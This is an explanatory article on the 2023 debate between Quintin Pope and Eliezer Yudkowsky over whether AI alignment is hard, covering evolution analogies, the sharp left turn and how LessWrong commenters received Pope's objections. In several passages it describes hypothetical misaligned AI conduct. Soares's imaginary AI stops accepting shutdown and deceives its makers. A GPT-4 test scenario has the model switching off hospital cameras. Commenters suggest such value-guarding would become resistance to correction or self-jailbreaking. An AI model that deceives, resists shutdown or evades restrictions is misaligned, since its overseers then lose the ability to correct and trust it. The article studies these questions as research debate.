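# How Quintin Pope's 2023 rebuttals of Yudkowsky and of the sharp left turn were received

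## What were Yudkowsky and Pope arguing about in 2023?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In the spring of 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Quintin Pope disagreed in public about how hard that problem is. Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, had warned about AI for about two decades and now thought it would almost certainly kill everyone. Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, thought this unlikely. Much of their disagreement was about human evolution. Yudkowsky regarded it as the only known case of a search process producing a general intelligence, and took it as a warning about AI training. Pope thought AI researchers could learn almost nothing from it.

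### The podcast and the reply

Yudkowsky put the case to a new audience on Bankless, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman's podcast about cryptocurrency and internet finance. The 98-minute episode, *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, came out on 20 February 2023. The hosts had planned to start with ChatGPT and work outwards. In Bankless' *Full Transcript*, Adams opens by telling listeners to skip the episode if they are not ready for an existential crisis, and Hoffman explains that they dropped their agenda partway through because nothing else on it seemed to matter.

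Yudkowsky worried about a future AI that could outdo all of humanity at every cognitive task, including building better AI. He thought ChatGPT was too weak to do serious harm. He expected the later system to have goals that took no account of people, because nobody knows how to control in detail what a trained AI ends up caring about. It would then use the atoms people are made of for something else. To test whether engineers have the control they need, he proposed asking an AI to make a copy of a strawberry, identical down to the cells, without destroying the world as a side effect. He thought that nobody could yet set that task safely, and that nobody could learn to by trial and error because the first serious error would kill everyone.

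Yudkowsky had argued all this at length the year before in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. In the preamble, he set a low standard for success, saying he would accept an AGI that could carry out some decisive feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought alignment was possible, and wrote that researchers with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he claimed they would not discover the textbook's contents in time.

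Pope answered a month after the podcast. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) goes through the episode in order, quoting claims and then disputing them. Pope had noticed that people who doubted Yudkowsky's conclusion seldom addressed the specific arguments for it, and he wrote as an alignment researcher familiar with those arguments. He estimated the chance of doom at around 5%. In *The conscience of AI*, an undated Oregon State University profile, he puts the chance of "pure AI doom" at less than 1%.

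Only some of Pope's objections were about evolution. He also expected existing training methods to keep improving without breaking the alignment techniques used with them, and he thought the minds engineers were likely to build would resemble human minds more than Yudkowsky believed. He expected AI abilities to rise more smoothly than Yudkowsky did, though not necessarily more slowly.

Pope based these views on shard theory, his own research approach, which studies how human values form through learning and reward and applies the findings to AI. In a June 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about alignment research, he argued that because nobody knows exactly what human values consist of, the safest way to reproduce them is to copy the process that produces them. He compared this to copying a painting by hand instead of photographing it. The copyist will get some details wrong that a camera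 would get right, but might preserve the texture of the brushwork, which a photograph loses. Pope wanted to copy the way one person learns over a lifetime, and he thought the evolution of the species was a poor guide to that process.

### Gradient descent and natural selection

A neural network's output for any input is determined by a very large set of numbers called weights. To train a network, engineers choose a loss function, a formula that measures error. For a language model, it measures how badly the network predicted the next piece of a text. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, then changes all the weights at once. Each step replaces the weights *w* with *w* − η∇L(*w*), where L is the loss, ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the length of the step. The engineers repeat this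 until the error stops falling by much. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual variant, estimates each step from a small random sample of the data.

Nobody writes skills or goals into the network by hand. Any skills or goals it has are whatever the accumulated small changes happened to produce, and researchers have trouble reading them off the weights afterwards. Yudkowsky called the result "giant inscrutable matrices".

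Natural selection works in a broadly similar way. Genes mutate, some organisms leave more descendants than others, and their genes become more common. This increases inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism's genes spread, counting the copies its relatives carry. Yudkowsky called both processes hill-climbing, meaning a long series of small changes that each raise a score, with no designer who understands the product.

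Both sides of the dispute use the terms "outer optimizer" and "inner optimizer." An outer optimizer is a slow process that selects or shapes a learner, and an inner optimizer is the faster learning that the learner then does for itself. For humans, natural selection is the outer optimizer, and the brain, which learns and plans within a single lifetime, is the inner one. In Yudkowsky's comparison, gradient descent corresponds to natural selection, and some learning or planning process that forms inside the trained network corresponds to the brain.

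Pope had rejected that pairing before the podcast. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI: inner alignment* (2022), he pointed out that evolution changes genes, genes specify how a brain learns, and only that learning changes what a person thinks and wants. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a network's cognition directly, much as experience adjusts a person's brain. On this account, training an AI is comparable to a person growing up, and nothing in AI development closely resembles evolution. Much of the later argument depends on which of these pairings a reader accepts.

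### What evolution was supposed to show about AI

People in this dispute draw two separate conclusions from human evolution, one about what goals AIs will acquire and one about how suddenly their abilities will grow.

Yudkowsky's argument about goals compared AI training to human evolution. For millions of generations, natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes. Yet no one had a concept of inclusive genetic fitness until scientists worked it out, and the people who now have the concept do not live by it. They use condoms, and men do not fight for places at the sperm bank, as Yudkowsky said on the podcast they would if a competent engineer had built them for reproduction. Evolution instead gave people various drives, including those for sex, sugar, salt and fat, which led to more descendants in the environment where they arose. Ice cream did not exist in that environment,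 but it satisfies the drives better than anything that did, and people want it whether or not it helps them to reproduce. This is called misgeneralization, in which behaviour that fitted the training situations departs from what was intended in new ones. By the same reasoning, an AI trained by gradient descent towards some target would come to want various things that went with the target during training but diverge from it later. Yudkowsky's example, which he called a wild guess, was that an AI trained very hard to predict humans might acquire a taste for small human-like things that are easier to predict than real people.

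Yudkowsky's most careful statement on the podcast was that no law guarantees that hard optimisation on a simple criterion yields a mind that wants that thing. The human case is enough to support this, because one counterexample refutes a law. He also said that the human outcome was the obvious thing to expect from AI. One case is thin support for that stronger claim, unless AI training resembles evolution in the respects that matter or some independent theory predicts the same result. *AGI Ruin* appeals to such a theory when it claims that the first solutions a realistic search finds will not be ones that pursue the target itself. Yudkowsky knew of at least one difference between the processes, that much less information passes through natural selection than through gradient descent. He thought this made matters worse for AI, because gradient descent could fill a system with thousands or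 millions of small wants, none of them quite what the engineer had in mind. Pope replied that evolution had no way to give people a value attached to an idea that none of them yet had.

The argument about suddenness draws on the history of human abilities rather than human goals. For most of the history of life, abilities changed at the pace of genetic change. Then one species went from stone tools to Moon landings very quickly by comparison. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes a human takeoff of about 50,000 years, with farming some 40,000 years in and most of the technology, including contraception, in a single burst near the end. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, states the inference from this plainly in order to attack it. The argument is that evolution built brains, which then gained abilities far faster than evolution had been adding them, so gradient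 descent will at some point build an inner process that gains abilities far faster than gradient descent can supply them, and AI ability will rise sharply within a short stretch of training. Pope answered that culture had caused the human jump, and that AI training has no equivalent untapped source of ability.

A reader can accept either argument without the other. An AI might acquire the wrong goals but improve gradually, so its builders could notice and correct them. It might also improve suddenly but keep the goals it had. The worst outcome requires both sudden improvement and the wrong goals.

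### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, named that combination the "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem: capabilities generalization, and the sharp left turn* (2022), he expects that a team will at some point have an AI that performs well so far outside its training that it can master physics, bioengineering and psychology, without specific training for its greatest feats, and that the properties that had made it seem aligned will at the same time turn out to be shallow and fail. The AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* similarly defines the term as capabilities generalising across many domains while the alignment that held at earlier stages does not.

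The idea comes from *AGI Ruin*, as Steven Byrnes's later review of the dispute, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), notes. Yudkowsky wrote there that capabilities generalise further than alignment once they start to generalise far. He reasoned that training will fix a system's false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but nothing in training pushes against a wrong goal if the system behaves well in every situation its trainers test, as it may. Soares compares this to a well: many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, so capable systems all slide towards the same place. What such a system is trying to achieve remains a free parameter, with no comparable slope towards the goals its makers prefer.

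Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company, OpenMind. It trains its AIs in video games and simulated worlds, teaches them to let certain characters remove them from play, and finds that they answer moral questions as well as any others. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the turn. Its improved ways of thinking carry over to new domains, but its willingness to be shut down does not, and it begins to deceive the staff when that is useful. So good behaviour before the turn is weak evidence about behaviour after it. Soares conceded that people who doubt him now are likely to go on doubting until it is too late.

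Soares's post uses both arguments from evolution. He calls the human failure to pursue genetic fitness the central analogy for the loss of alignment. He answers the objection that several AIs of similar strength would keep one another in check by pointing to how sharply humans raised the animal records for airspeed, altitude and cargo. His picture of the well is a further argument that could hold even if both analogies failed.

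Soares said that by a sharp left turn he did not mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly rewrites itself to become smarter. That could be one way for the turn to happen, but humans far surpassed the other animals without it. Fast takeoff is a broader term still, for any rapid rise of AI from roughly human to far greater ability, whatever the cause. Pope denies that evolution gives evidence for a sharp left turn, but he still thinks a fast takeoff is possible.

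### Where and when they argued

Most of the exchange took place on LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky founded, and on the Alignment Forum, its smaller sister site for technical research, where only approved members post. Posts on the Forum also appear on LessWrong. Readers vote posts and comments up or down to produce a score called karma, and votes from users with more standing count for more. The two sites keep separate scores. One saved copy of Pope's April essay, for example, shows 149 on LessWrong and 44 on the Forum. LessWrong holds an Annual Review, in which users reassess and vote on posts at least a year old to find those of lasting value.

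The main events came in this order:

- In 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, and Soares followed with the post that named the sharp left turn.
- In August 2022 Pope published *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, which deals with the argument about goals and promises a second part on the sharp left turn.
- On 20 February 2023 Bankless released its interview with Yudkowsky.
- On 21 March 2023 Pope posted the objections to it.
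- On 11 April 2023 he posted *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which takes up the argument about suddenness.
- On 29 September 2023 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave the April essay a joint first prize in a contest on AI risk, as Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported.
- The prize drew new replies from critics, among them *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, which gives the award as its reason for answering.

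## How did Pope's objections fare in the comment thread?

*My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* drew 230 comments on LessWrong. The most thorough came from Vaniver, a longtime user of the site, who went through the post point by point and often defended Yudkowsky. Pope answered only some of these replies. Steven Byrnes and Alex Turner, two alignment researchers who had given Pope feedback on the post, also commented, and Byrnes did not always side with Pope.

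Readers asked why Pope had answered a podcast when Yudkowsky had set out his views more carefully in writing. Pope explained that he had been working on a reply to every argument for doom he had ever heard, but kept getting discouraged by how many there were. That reply would probably have been at least three times as long as the podcast post, which itself ran to more than 9,000 words. Limiting himself to the podcast let him finish something, and he didn't think Yudkowsky had simplified his arguments very much for it. Pope had also already responded to one of Yudkowsky's written arguments, a numbered item in *AGI Ruin*, in a 2022 post on evolution. In seven months, that post got less than 5% as many comments as the podcast post got in a day.

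### How unlike us could an AI's mind be?

Yudkowsky asked the podcast's listeners to picture all possible minds as a giant sphere, with every human in one tiny region of it. In this picture, people differ only as much as cars of the same make and model with different paint, and a mind from elsewhere in the sphere would have little in common with any human.

Pope thought the sphere was extremely misleading because real data with many dimensions almost never fill their space. They cluster on manifolds, which are shapes with fewer dimensions than the space around them, like a one-dimensional piece of string in a three-dimensional room. He expected the minds engineers could build in the near future to lie on a small manifold too, because few learning methods work well and the training data came mostly from human writing. Researchers who were only trying to build better language models had ended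 up with something like the brain's method, which is mostly prediction plus a little reinforcement learning (training by reward).

Pope's most striking evidence was an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights that researchers had trained by adjusting only 40 numbers. In this kind of scheme, the weights are *w* = *w*₀ + *Pz*, where *w*₀ is a starting point, *z* is the list of 40 adjustable numbers, and *P* is a fixed table that converts those numbers into changes to all the weights. The weights therefore stay within a 40-dimensional slice of the full weight space. Pope also cited work in which researchers joined parts of separately trained networks without retraining them, which suggests that the networks had learned similar internal representations.

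One commenter found the figure of 40 almost unbelievable, then looked at the paper and noticed that the researchers had chosen the slice carefully. They had derived it from the path the weights took during ordinary training. The result is therefore good evidence about the shape of one training path, but much weaker evidence about how far apart two networks trained on different data would end up, and weaker still about the distance between a network and a person.

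Vaniver accepted what Pope wrote about manifolds but didn't see how it contradicted Yudkowsky. If all humans are one model of car in different paint, then they vary along very few dimensions. Yudkowsky's picture is roughly that minds have, say, 40 dimensions that matter and humans vary on only three of them. Vaniver thought this picture would be comically wrong if Yudkowsky had imagined 40 million dimensions, but doubted that he had.

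Pope answered that his emphasis was on the data. He argued that a network's design and training method contribute little information to the finished mind compared with what it learns from, so training on human writing can bring an AI close to humans in values and behaviour even if its design is quite unlike a brain. He granted that there were still huge gaps between a language model's training data and a brain's. The argument from data is better than the one about dimensions, because a space with few dimensions can still be very wide. One reader objected that data could hardly explain the difference between an ordinary person and a genius, whose early experiences are much alike. Another doubted that a nearly human AI would be any comfort, because it might want to torture people, while an AI that only wanted to make paperclips would have no interest in doing so.

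Human writing also shapes models less than it did in 2023. Developers still start by training on it, but they have since added a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

### Is copying a strawberry a goal or a task?

On the podcast, Yudkowsky said the difficulty was aligning an AI "on a task like" his strawberry test, and that he wouldn't call it difficult to align one with our basic notions of morality.

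Pope took this as a demand for an AI that values only duplicating a strawberry. He wrote that nobody could raise a child to be like that, so Yudkowsky was asking for a way of forming values fundamentally different from the only one known to produce human values. Pope also rejected the assumption that a good alignment technique should work equally well for every goal. In deep learning, how easily engineers can instill a behaviour depends roughly on how many examples of it they have. They have many examples of people behaving decently, supervising AIs and doing research, but practically none of people duplicating strawberries. He would train an AI on broad objectives such as following instructions and not disrupting things, then have it work towards duplicating the strawberry through many steps of research under human supervision. He saw no reason to want a technique that worked for any goal,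 since it would make it easy to build an AI obsessed with paperclips.

Several commenters thought Pope had misread the strawberry example. One wrote that the strawberry is just an instruction, and that the value in question is to avoid destroying the world while carrying it out. Vaniver explained that Yudkowsky would pick such an odd instruction because it is easy to state but impossible to carry out without new science and engineering. Anyone who wants AIs to staff an enormous research project, or to stop others from deploying dangerous systems without stunting humanity's future, needs to solve that problem, although a company that only wants customer-service bots does not. There are few examples of people doing those things either, so Pope's observation that alignment follows the data counts against him here.

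Byrnes changed his mind during the exchange. He first agreed with Pope that no known method could set an AI's motives with surgical precision, but insisted that such a method would be very useful and was worth thinking about. He then realised that he had been confusing an AI whose sole motive is to duplicate a strawberry with an AI that duplicates one without destroying the world, whatever its motives. Yudkowsky had definitely talked about the second, but Byrnes wasn't sure Yudkowsky had ever talked about the first, and suspected that he had got that idea from Pope's post. Byrnes crossed out one of his paragraphs and apologised.

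He reasoned that any AI with decent human motives and the ability to develop advanced technology could solve the strawberry problem. Other AIs might solve it too, so solving it cannot be harder than building an AI with both the ability and the motives. This corrects Pope, but it is also awkward for Yudkowsky, who had spoken as if morality were the easier part. Vaniver suggested a way to reconcile them. An AI might easily imitate ordinary morality, but ordinary morality would give little protection once the AI began making large changes to the world. Much of medical ethics, for instance, deals with the difficulty of being both a doctor and a human, and it isn't obvious what the rules should be for a machine.

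Pope's plan of many supervised steps directly answers Yudkowsky's challenge once the strawberry is understood as a task. The plan works only if good behaviour learned from examples carries over to research that has no examples, and nobody in the thread had evidence about whether it does.

### Does alignment have an adversary?

Yudkowsky wants alignment researchers to adopt what the cryptographer Bruce Schneier calls the security mindset, which means thinking about how things can be made to fail. Pope took him to be claiming that intuitions from computer security are a good guide to alignment, and he thought machine learning was too strange for that. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a network with little loss of performance. They can also train one model separately on several tasks, add up the changes to its weights, and get a model that is good at all of them. They can usually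 double a model's size without problems, whereas a rocket explodes if its fuel tank is doubled in size.

Pope's main point was that alignment usually has no opponent. Attackers will adapt to a security measure that stops 99% of new attacks until it stops almost none, but gradient descent won't adapt to defeat a training technique that gives an AI good values 99% of the time. Pope considered such a technique very close to a full solution, and thought developers could close most of the remaining gap by training several AIs and having them check one another. That would help only if the AIs failed independently, because they would share any flaw that affected every training run and might not notice it. Another commenter thought 99% was not close at all, because a system that ends up making every important decision has to be right in the extreme cases too.

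Vaniver argued that security differs from ordinary software engineering in whether the system is "thinking back", and that a very basic skill in alignment is asking what happens if the AI thinks about a proposal. Pope replied that the laws governing training do not think back. He granted that a misaligned AI would, and that security mindset would then be appropriate, but said the research problem is to avoid making one. Vaniver agreed with all of this but thought Pope drew the wrong conclusion from it. In Vaniver's view, training is a search for a program that scores well on a given loss function and data set. The search itself isn't adversarial, but it may well find a program that tries to trick people, depending on the loss function and data the engineers choose, so they need security mindset when choosing them. By this point the two disagreed about how many of the available choices lead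 to a misaligned AI, and neither had a way to count them.

Yudkowsky's side had described the problem in similar terms before. According to *AI safety mindset*, an entry on Arbital, an explanatory website Yudkowsky helped found, the strain on designers comes from trying to configure a smarter-than-human AI so that it doesn't become adversarial. Pope wanted the same thing and acknowledged that Yudkowsky did too, but he thought it would be much easier than Yudkowsky did.

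Pope also argued that good values can't require immunity to every bad input, since enough pain, starvation or exhaustion would make anyone behave badly, however moral they are. He thought what mattered was whether people steer away from such inputs, and that GPT-4 already had a weak preference for doing so. He gave it a made-up hospital scenario about an attempt to corrupt its judgement. In a fifth of runs, GPT-4 replied that it couldn't control the cameras. In the rest, it turned them off about half the time and almost always alerted the staff. Vaniver thought Pope was definitely right that an AI could protect its own values in this way, but expected the same preference to make it resist correction by its developers. Vaniver also didn't accept humans as an example of successful alignment, since some of them seemed to be on track to build something that would kill everyone, including themselves.

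Pope had also pointed out that users jailbreak ChatGPT, meaning they find prompts that get round its restrictions, but that ChatGPT doesn't try to jailbreak itself. One commenter replied that an AI agent with a lasting goal would have a reason to try, because getting round restrictions is useful for almost any goal. In 2023 ChatGPT mostly answered one message at a time. The leading models of 2026 work as agents on tasks that can take a person a day or more, so the commenter's case is now the relevant one.

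In a related dispute about how people become experts, Yudkowsky said that people in cryptography learn by breaking systems, and that AI needs people like that. Pope objected that in alignment nobody can agree on what counts as a break. He gave the example of "optimization demons", self-reinforcing patterns that persist by exploiting flaws in a search process. A LessWrong user had constructed a 16-dimensional case in which gradient descent produced one. About two and a half years later, Ulisse Mini tried it with 1,000 dimensions and got very different results, which weakly suggested that demons are less of a problem in larger systems. People disagreed about what either result meant. Pope thought that if networks develop such patterns then brains probably do too, and that the patterns might even be part of how human values form. Vaniver agreed about brains but thought the patterns were more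 like a cancer of the mind than a source of values.

### Was Yudkowsky wrong about neural networks?

Yudkowsky told the podcast's hosts that optimists had not yet run into the real problems of alignment and were waiting for reality to turn them into "grizzled old cynics". Pope found this patronising and replied that in machine learning the cynics had been wrong. Learning theorists had expected very large networks to memorise their training data and fail on anything new, and they revised the theory only after the networks worked.

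Pope counted Yudkowsky among these cynics based on a 2008 essay. In it, Yudkowsky mocked people who build a neural network, note that it is massively parallel like the brain, and wait for intelligence to emerge. He called this "science by voodoo doll" and pointed out that earthworms have neurons too.

Turner went further. He read the essay as a confident dismissal of neural networks, on possibly the most important question for an intelligence researcher to get right. He also saw the same style of reasoning in Yudkowsky's recent work on alignment. In a published debate with the blogger Scott Alexander about whether an AI could learn "don't steal" instead of "don't get caught", Yudkowsky had claimed that no amount of gradient descent would produce an AI resembling "an evolved human with 7.5MB of brain-wiring information and a childhood". Turner thought the inference was invalid. Copying one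 feature of a bird won't make a machine fly, but it doesn't follow that a flying machine has to be as similar to a bird as birds are to each other. Yudkowsky had demanded that degree of similarity between networks and brains in 2008.

Yudkowsky's defenders said he was right to attack the argument that resembling a brain in one respect makes a network intelligent. They argued that today's language models are capable because training has tuned them to predict an enormous amount of human text, and that the same network trained only on chess would lack that breadth. Rafael Harth pointed out that a person can believe a conclusion and also think that almost everyone who believes it has poor reasons. Another commenter found a second essay from 2008 in which Yudkowsky answered someone who admired neural networks for solving problems in ways nobody understood. Yudkowsky didn't deny that they solved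 the problems, but replied that it was bad not to know how. Vaniver thought the first essay had held up well, because someone whose only plan was to make a network wider would not have reached general intelligence.

Turner conceded that he had presented his own interpretation as Yudkowsky's words, and edited his comment. He also cited stronger evidence from 2008, when Yudkowsky wrote that he was "no fan of neurons" and that neural networks had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years. A third commenter added that Yudkowsky had listed neural networks among the ways people convince themselves that they can build an AI without understanding intelligence. This commenter thought the lack of understanding mattered less than Yudkowsky supposed, citing the Montgolfier brothers, who built balloons that flew while wrongly believing that smoke lifted them.

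So Yudkowsky was right about the argument but doubtful about the technology, as many people were. Gwern Branwen, who wrote an early essay on what happens when networks get larger, has recalled how unimpressive they were in 2008 and how few people on the site expected much of them soon. In his view, the mistake was about timing, and Yudkowsky has admitted it. Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2023 that GPT-4 had gone further than he had expected from simply stacking more layers of transformers, the type of network behind language models. When asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. The leading AI systems of 2026 are all neural networks, so the dispute about capability is settled. Turner had shown that Yudkowsky relied on similar reasoning about alignment. An earlier bad forecast doesn't make the later argument wrong, but it is a reason to want that argument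 spelled out before trusting the intuition behind it.

Pope gave another example of what he considered Yudkowsky's poor intuition, involving generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN is a pair of networks in which one makes images, the other learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Yudkowsky had argued that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's complicated plans would not work the first time, and in doing so had assumed that GANs hadn't either. But according to their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, GANs worked on the first attempt, in less than 24 hours. Pope thought the difficulty of machine learning should be easier to judge than that of alignment, because there are many more past cases to learn from, yet Yudkowsky had got one of those cases wrong.

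Vaniver conceded that this was a point against Yudkowsky. But GANs are finicky, and Vaniver had heard rumours that many people tried similar ideas and failed before Goodfellow succeeded. Goodfellow may have been unusually good at it. It is hard to know, since researchers seldom publish their failures. One example is also not much to judge anyone's intuition by.

### If Yudkowsky is wrong, does that make things better or worse?

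Near the end of the podcast, Yudkowsky said he was certainly wrong about something, and compared the situation to building a rocket for the first time. He said you would expect to get something wrong, but it would be surprising if the mistake made the rocket go twice as high on half the fuel.

In speech it is unclear whose mistake Yudkowsky meant, and Pope noticed the ambiguity only when he read his own transcript. If Yudkowsky meant the optimists, Pope objected only to the comparison with rockets, since people who think alignment is easy should think it harder when they find an error in their reasoning. Pope thought it more likely that Yudkowsky meant himself, which would make the remark an extremely serious mistake, because someone whose arguments all point towards doom should, on average, become less confident of doom when one of them fails. On this view, Yudkowsky is like a commentator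 explaining why a rocket won't fly, rather than the engineer explaining why it will, and if the commentator is wrong about how rockets work, the rocket is more likely to fly. The only kind of exception Pope could think of was that Yudkowsky might have started with a one-in-a-million chance of survival and then found enough encouraging evidence to raise it to one in ten thousand, but nothing else Yudkowsky had said suggested that.

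Vaniver also thought Yudkowsky meant himself, but took the remark as a general observation about engineering. When a design doesn't work the way its engineer believed, it usually performs worse than planned, because plans tend to be optimistic. Byrnes didn't think the analogy held, because people often notice a technical problem but overlook a clever solution, and the task then turns out to be easier than they thought. He added that this was a narrow point and that speaking without preparation is hard. Vaniver replied that solving a technical problem by accident would be unusual, but then more or less granted Pope's objection by admitting that something in the argument was "weirdly unspoken". Yudkowsky had treated his own errors as if people in general made them. People who build things tend to underestimate the difficulty, but outside observers quite often overestimate it, and Yudkowsky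 had not explained why he belonged in the first group.

### Does a system trained to predict want to predict?

Pope also disputed Yudkowsky's guess about an AI with a taste for small, easily predicted human-like things. He replied that training a system towards an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximising that objective. He argued that GPT models predict text without having that as a goal, and that water loses gravitational energy by running downhill but doesn't dig out lakebeds to lose more. He added that language models told in a prompt that they could influence their future training data did not simply pick the most predictable texts. Pope also said the human brain is heavily optimised to predict what the eyes will see next, and asked whether any reader had ever wanted to sit in a dark room to make those predictions more accurate.

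Some readers said they had. One reported that very thought. Another remembered a history class in which so many people were talking at once that it was hard to bear. A third, who had suffered a stroke and was getting wildly abnormal visual input, found it a huge relief when hospital staff put them in a dark room.

Pope added an edit admitting that he had overclaimed about humans and thanking Nate Showell and Daniel Filan for making him think about it more carefully. He wrote that the brain uses some measures of its own activity to compute reward, and that some of these may correlate with predictable surroundings. He added that people may also come to dislike unpredictable scenes because bad things have tended to follow them. He still thought that few people care much about the long-run accuracy of their visual predictions, and he took this as evidence against the idea that predictors come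 to value prediction.

Another commenter pointed out a problem that the edit did not address: Yudkowsky had guessed that the AI would like things that are easy to predict, not that it would value accurate prediction for its own sake. The human equivalent would be liking sights that are easy to predict, and one reader suggested that the pleasure people take in regular patterns in art might be an example. Since Yudkowsky had offered the idea only as a guess, refuting it would not have weakened his case much.

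### The tally

Pope also objected that Yudkowsky's definition of superintelligence, outdoing all of humanity at every cognitive task, set too high a bar for danger. He noted that GPT-4 did well on difficult exams but couldn't reliably count the words in a sentence (current models can). Vaniver replied that Yudkowsky would agree that a less capable system could be dangerous, and had given that definition only because the host asked how superintelligence differs from general intelligence.

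The other objection concerned the board game Go. Programs went from competing with professionals to beating the world champion in about a year, which Yudkowsky took as a sign of how fast AI could pass human ability. Pope replied that AI often improves suddenly at single tasks but more smoothly across many. A program could learn to sort lists better than any human in about a second, and nobody would conclude anything about general intelligence from that. Go also has exact rules for who has won, so a program can practise without human help, whereas nobody could automatically generate a million scientific advances and score them. Hardly anyone in the thread disputed this. Mathematics has since become a partial exception, because software can check a proof without human judgement.

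| Pope's objection | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry task | Corrected | He treated a task as the AI's only goal |
| Definition of superintelligence | Corrected | Yudkowsky was answering a different question |
| Dark room | Corrected in part | Pope withdrew some of the claim about humans |
| Width of mind space | Narrowed | The case now depends on human data, not on the number of dimensions |
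| Security mindset | Narrowed | Both sides agree that training is no adversary and that a misaligned AI would be |
| Neural networks in 2008 | Narrowed | Yudkowsky doubted them, but his argument about brains was sound |
| GANs | Left standing | Vaniver conceded the point |
| Rocket remark | Left standing | Vaniver ended up with much the same complaint |
| Go | Left standing | It met almost no opposition |

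The objections that the thread left intact are mostly about how far to trust Yudkowsky's judgement. The ones that were corrected or narrowed bear more directly on whether alignment is hard. On that question, participants mainly established what the two sides would have to find out.

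## Do human desires show that trained AIs will pursue the wrong goals?

Yudkowsky's main evidence that training can produce unintended goals was human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, but it produced people who eat ice cream and use condoms. Pope thought this had almost no bearing on AI. Other writers on LessWrong went further and denied that evolution had failed, or that it had ever had a goal.

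The disagreement was narrower than it seemed, because nearly everyone accepted that a process can favour one thing and produce minds that want another. They disagreed about how likely gradient descent is to do the same, and about whether the human case helps to estimate that likelihood.

### What natural selection could act on

Pope gave the shortest version of his argument in a comment on Soares's post *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), and later quoted the comment in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. The argument builds on his earlier point that evolution changes genes, while values form through learning, so selection can influence values only indirectly, through the learning process and the brain's reward circuits.

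Selection also couldn't have favoured brains that valued genetic fitness, because none of our ancestors could think about it. Biologists had no such concept until 1964. Selection instead favoured brains that valued things people could already recognise and that tended to help their genes. Pope thought it would be an enormous coincidence if reward circuits shaped in this way also made modern people care about fitness once it was explained to them. He compared it to landing a plane at a particular airport without knowing where the airport is, when all you can choose is the shape of the fuselage at takeoff.

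Pope argued that gradient descent differs on both counts. It adjusts the network's cognition directly, and an AI will presumably have a concept of human values while its developers are still training it. He added that an action's effect on genetic fitness shows up over generations, so a brain that learns from rewards within one lifetime could hardly ever receive a reward that tracked that effect.

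The claim is easier to judge in terms of probability. Let *H* be the hypothesis that training usually produces the wrong goals, and let *E* be the observation that people don't pursue genetic fitness. By Bayes' rule:

odds of *H* after seeing *E* = odds of *H* before × P(*E* if *H* is true) / P(*E* if *H* is false)

Pope claims that the missing concept made *E* nearly certain either way. If so, the fraction is close to 1, and the observation should not change anyone's mind about AI. Alex Flint restated Pope's argument as a chain from blueprint to agent to behaviour, with evolution working on the blueprint and machine learning on the agent. Pope agreed, and added that people would have failed to value fitness even in a world where AI training never produced a wrong goal.

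James Payor disputed both halves of the argument. Payor argued that gradient descent, like evolution, makes whatever small changes improve the score, regardless of how they improve it. It doesn't find an AI's values in a separate module that it can adjust. Payor expected it to build up a tangle that further training would not sort out. As possible evidence, Payor noted that language models easily learn to fill in missing text if developers train them to do so from the start, but finished models are hard to retrain for it. Payor also thought our ancestors did have a sense of how many descendants they had and how powerful their family was.

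Pope replied that those ideas are only related to genetic fitness, and that people are indeed more likely to value them than fitness itself, as his account predicts. Another critic raised a harder case, since people have always known what grandchildren are. Planning to have as many as possible would serve genetic fitness far better than the mixture of drives people have, and selection could have made that wish dominate. Yet comfort, curiosity, competition and status almost always outweigh it. The lack of a concept of genetic fitness therefore explains why nobody valued fitness itself, but not why the desire for many grandchildren, the best available substitute, stayed so weak.

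The human wish for grandchildren may be weak because planning takes a lot of mental effort and is prone to error. Another commenter suggested that for most of our evolution, a human who deliberately maximised fitness would have done worse than one with some right answers built in, because there were too many ways to get the calculation wrong. If so, the wish is weak because of the limits of brains as well as the limits of selection. The same weakness would carry over to AI only where shortcuts also beat planning in training.

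### One training run or two

The comments on the podcast post prompted Pope to add a long edit comparing human and AI learning on three levels.

| Level | In people | In AIs | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Genome | Training code | Sets up the learning process |
| Middle | Connectome, the pattern of connections between neurons | Weights | Stores what the learner has learned |
| Bottom | Activity of neurons | Activity of the network's units | Applies stored information to the present situation |

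The training code specifies things such as how the network's layers connect, how to calculate the loss, and how the weights should change in response. The learner's experience then fills the middle level. Pope acknowledged that the human genome wires some circuits directly, such as those that regulate the heartbeat and probably the reflex of pulling back from a hot stove. He also noted that reward circuits influence which values people learn, so people don't start as blank slates. But evolution doesn't pass on what one generation has learned, so children have to learn it again from their surroundings, which include their parents.

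In machine learning, misgeneralization occurs when a system trained in one environment behaves differently in another, with the same weights. Pope pointed out that modern people never learned in the ancestral environment. Hunter-gatherers learned there, and modern people started afresh and learned in the modern environment, so the two groups are separate training runs with roughly the same code and different data. Two systems with different training usually differ more in their behaviour than one system does across two environments. Treating human history as a single run therefore leads people to expect AI to be less stable than it is.

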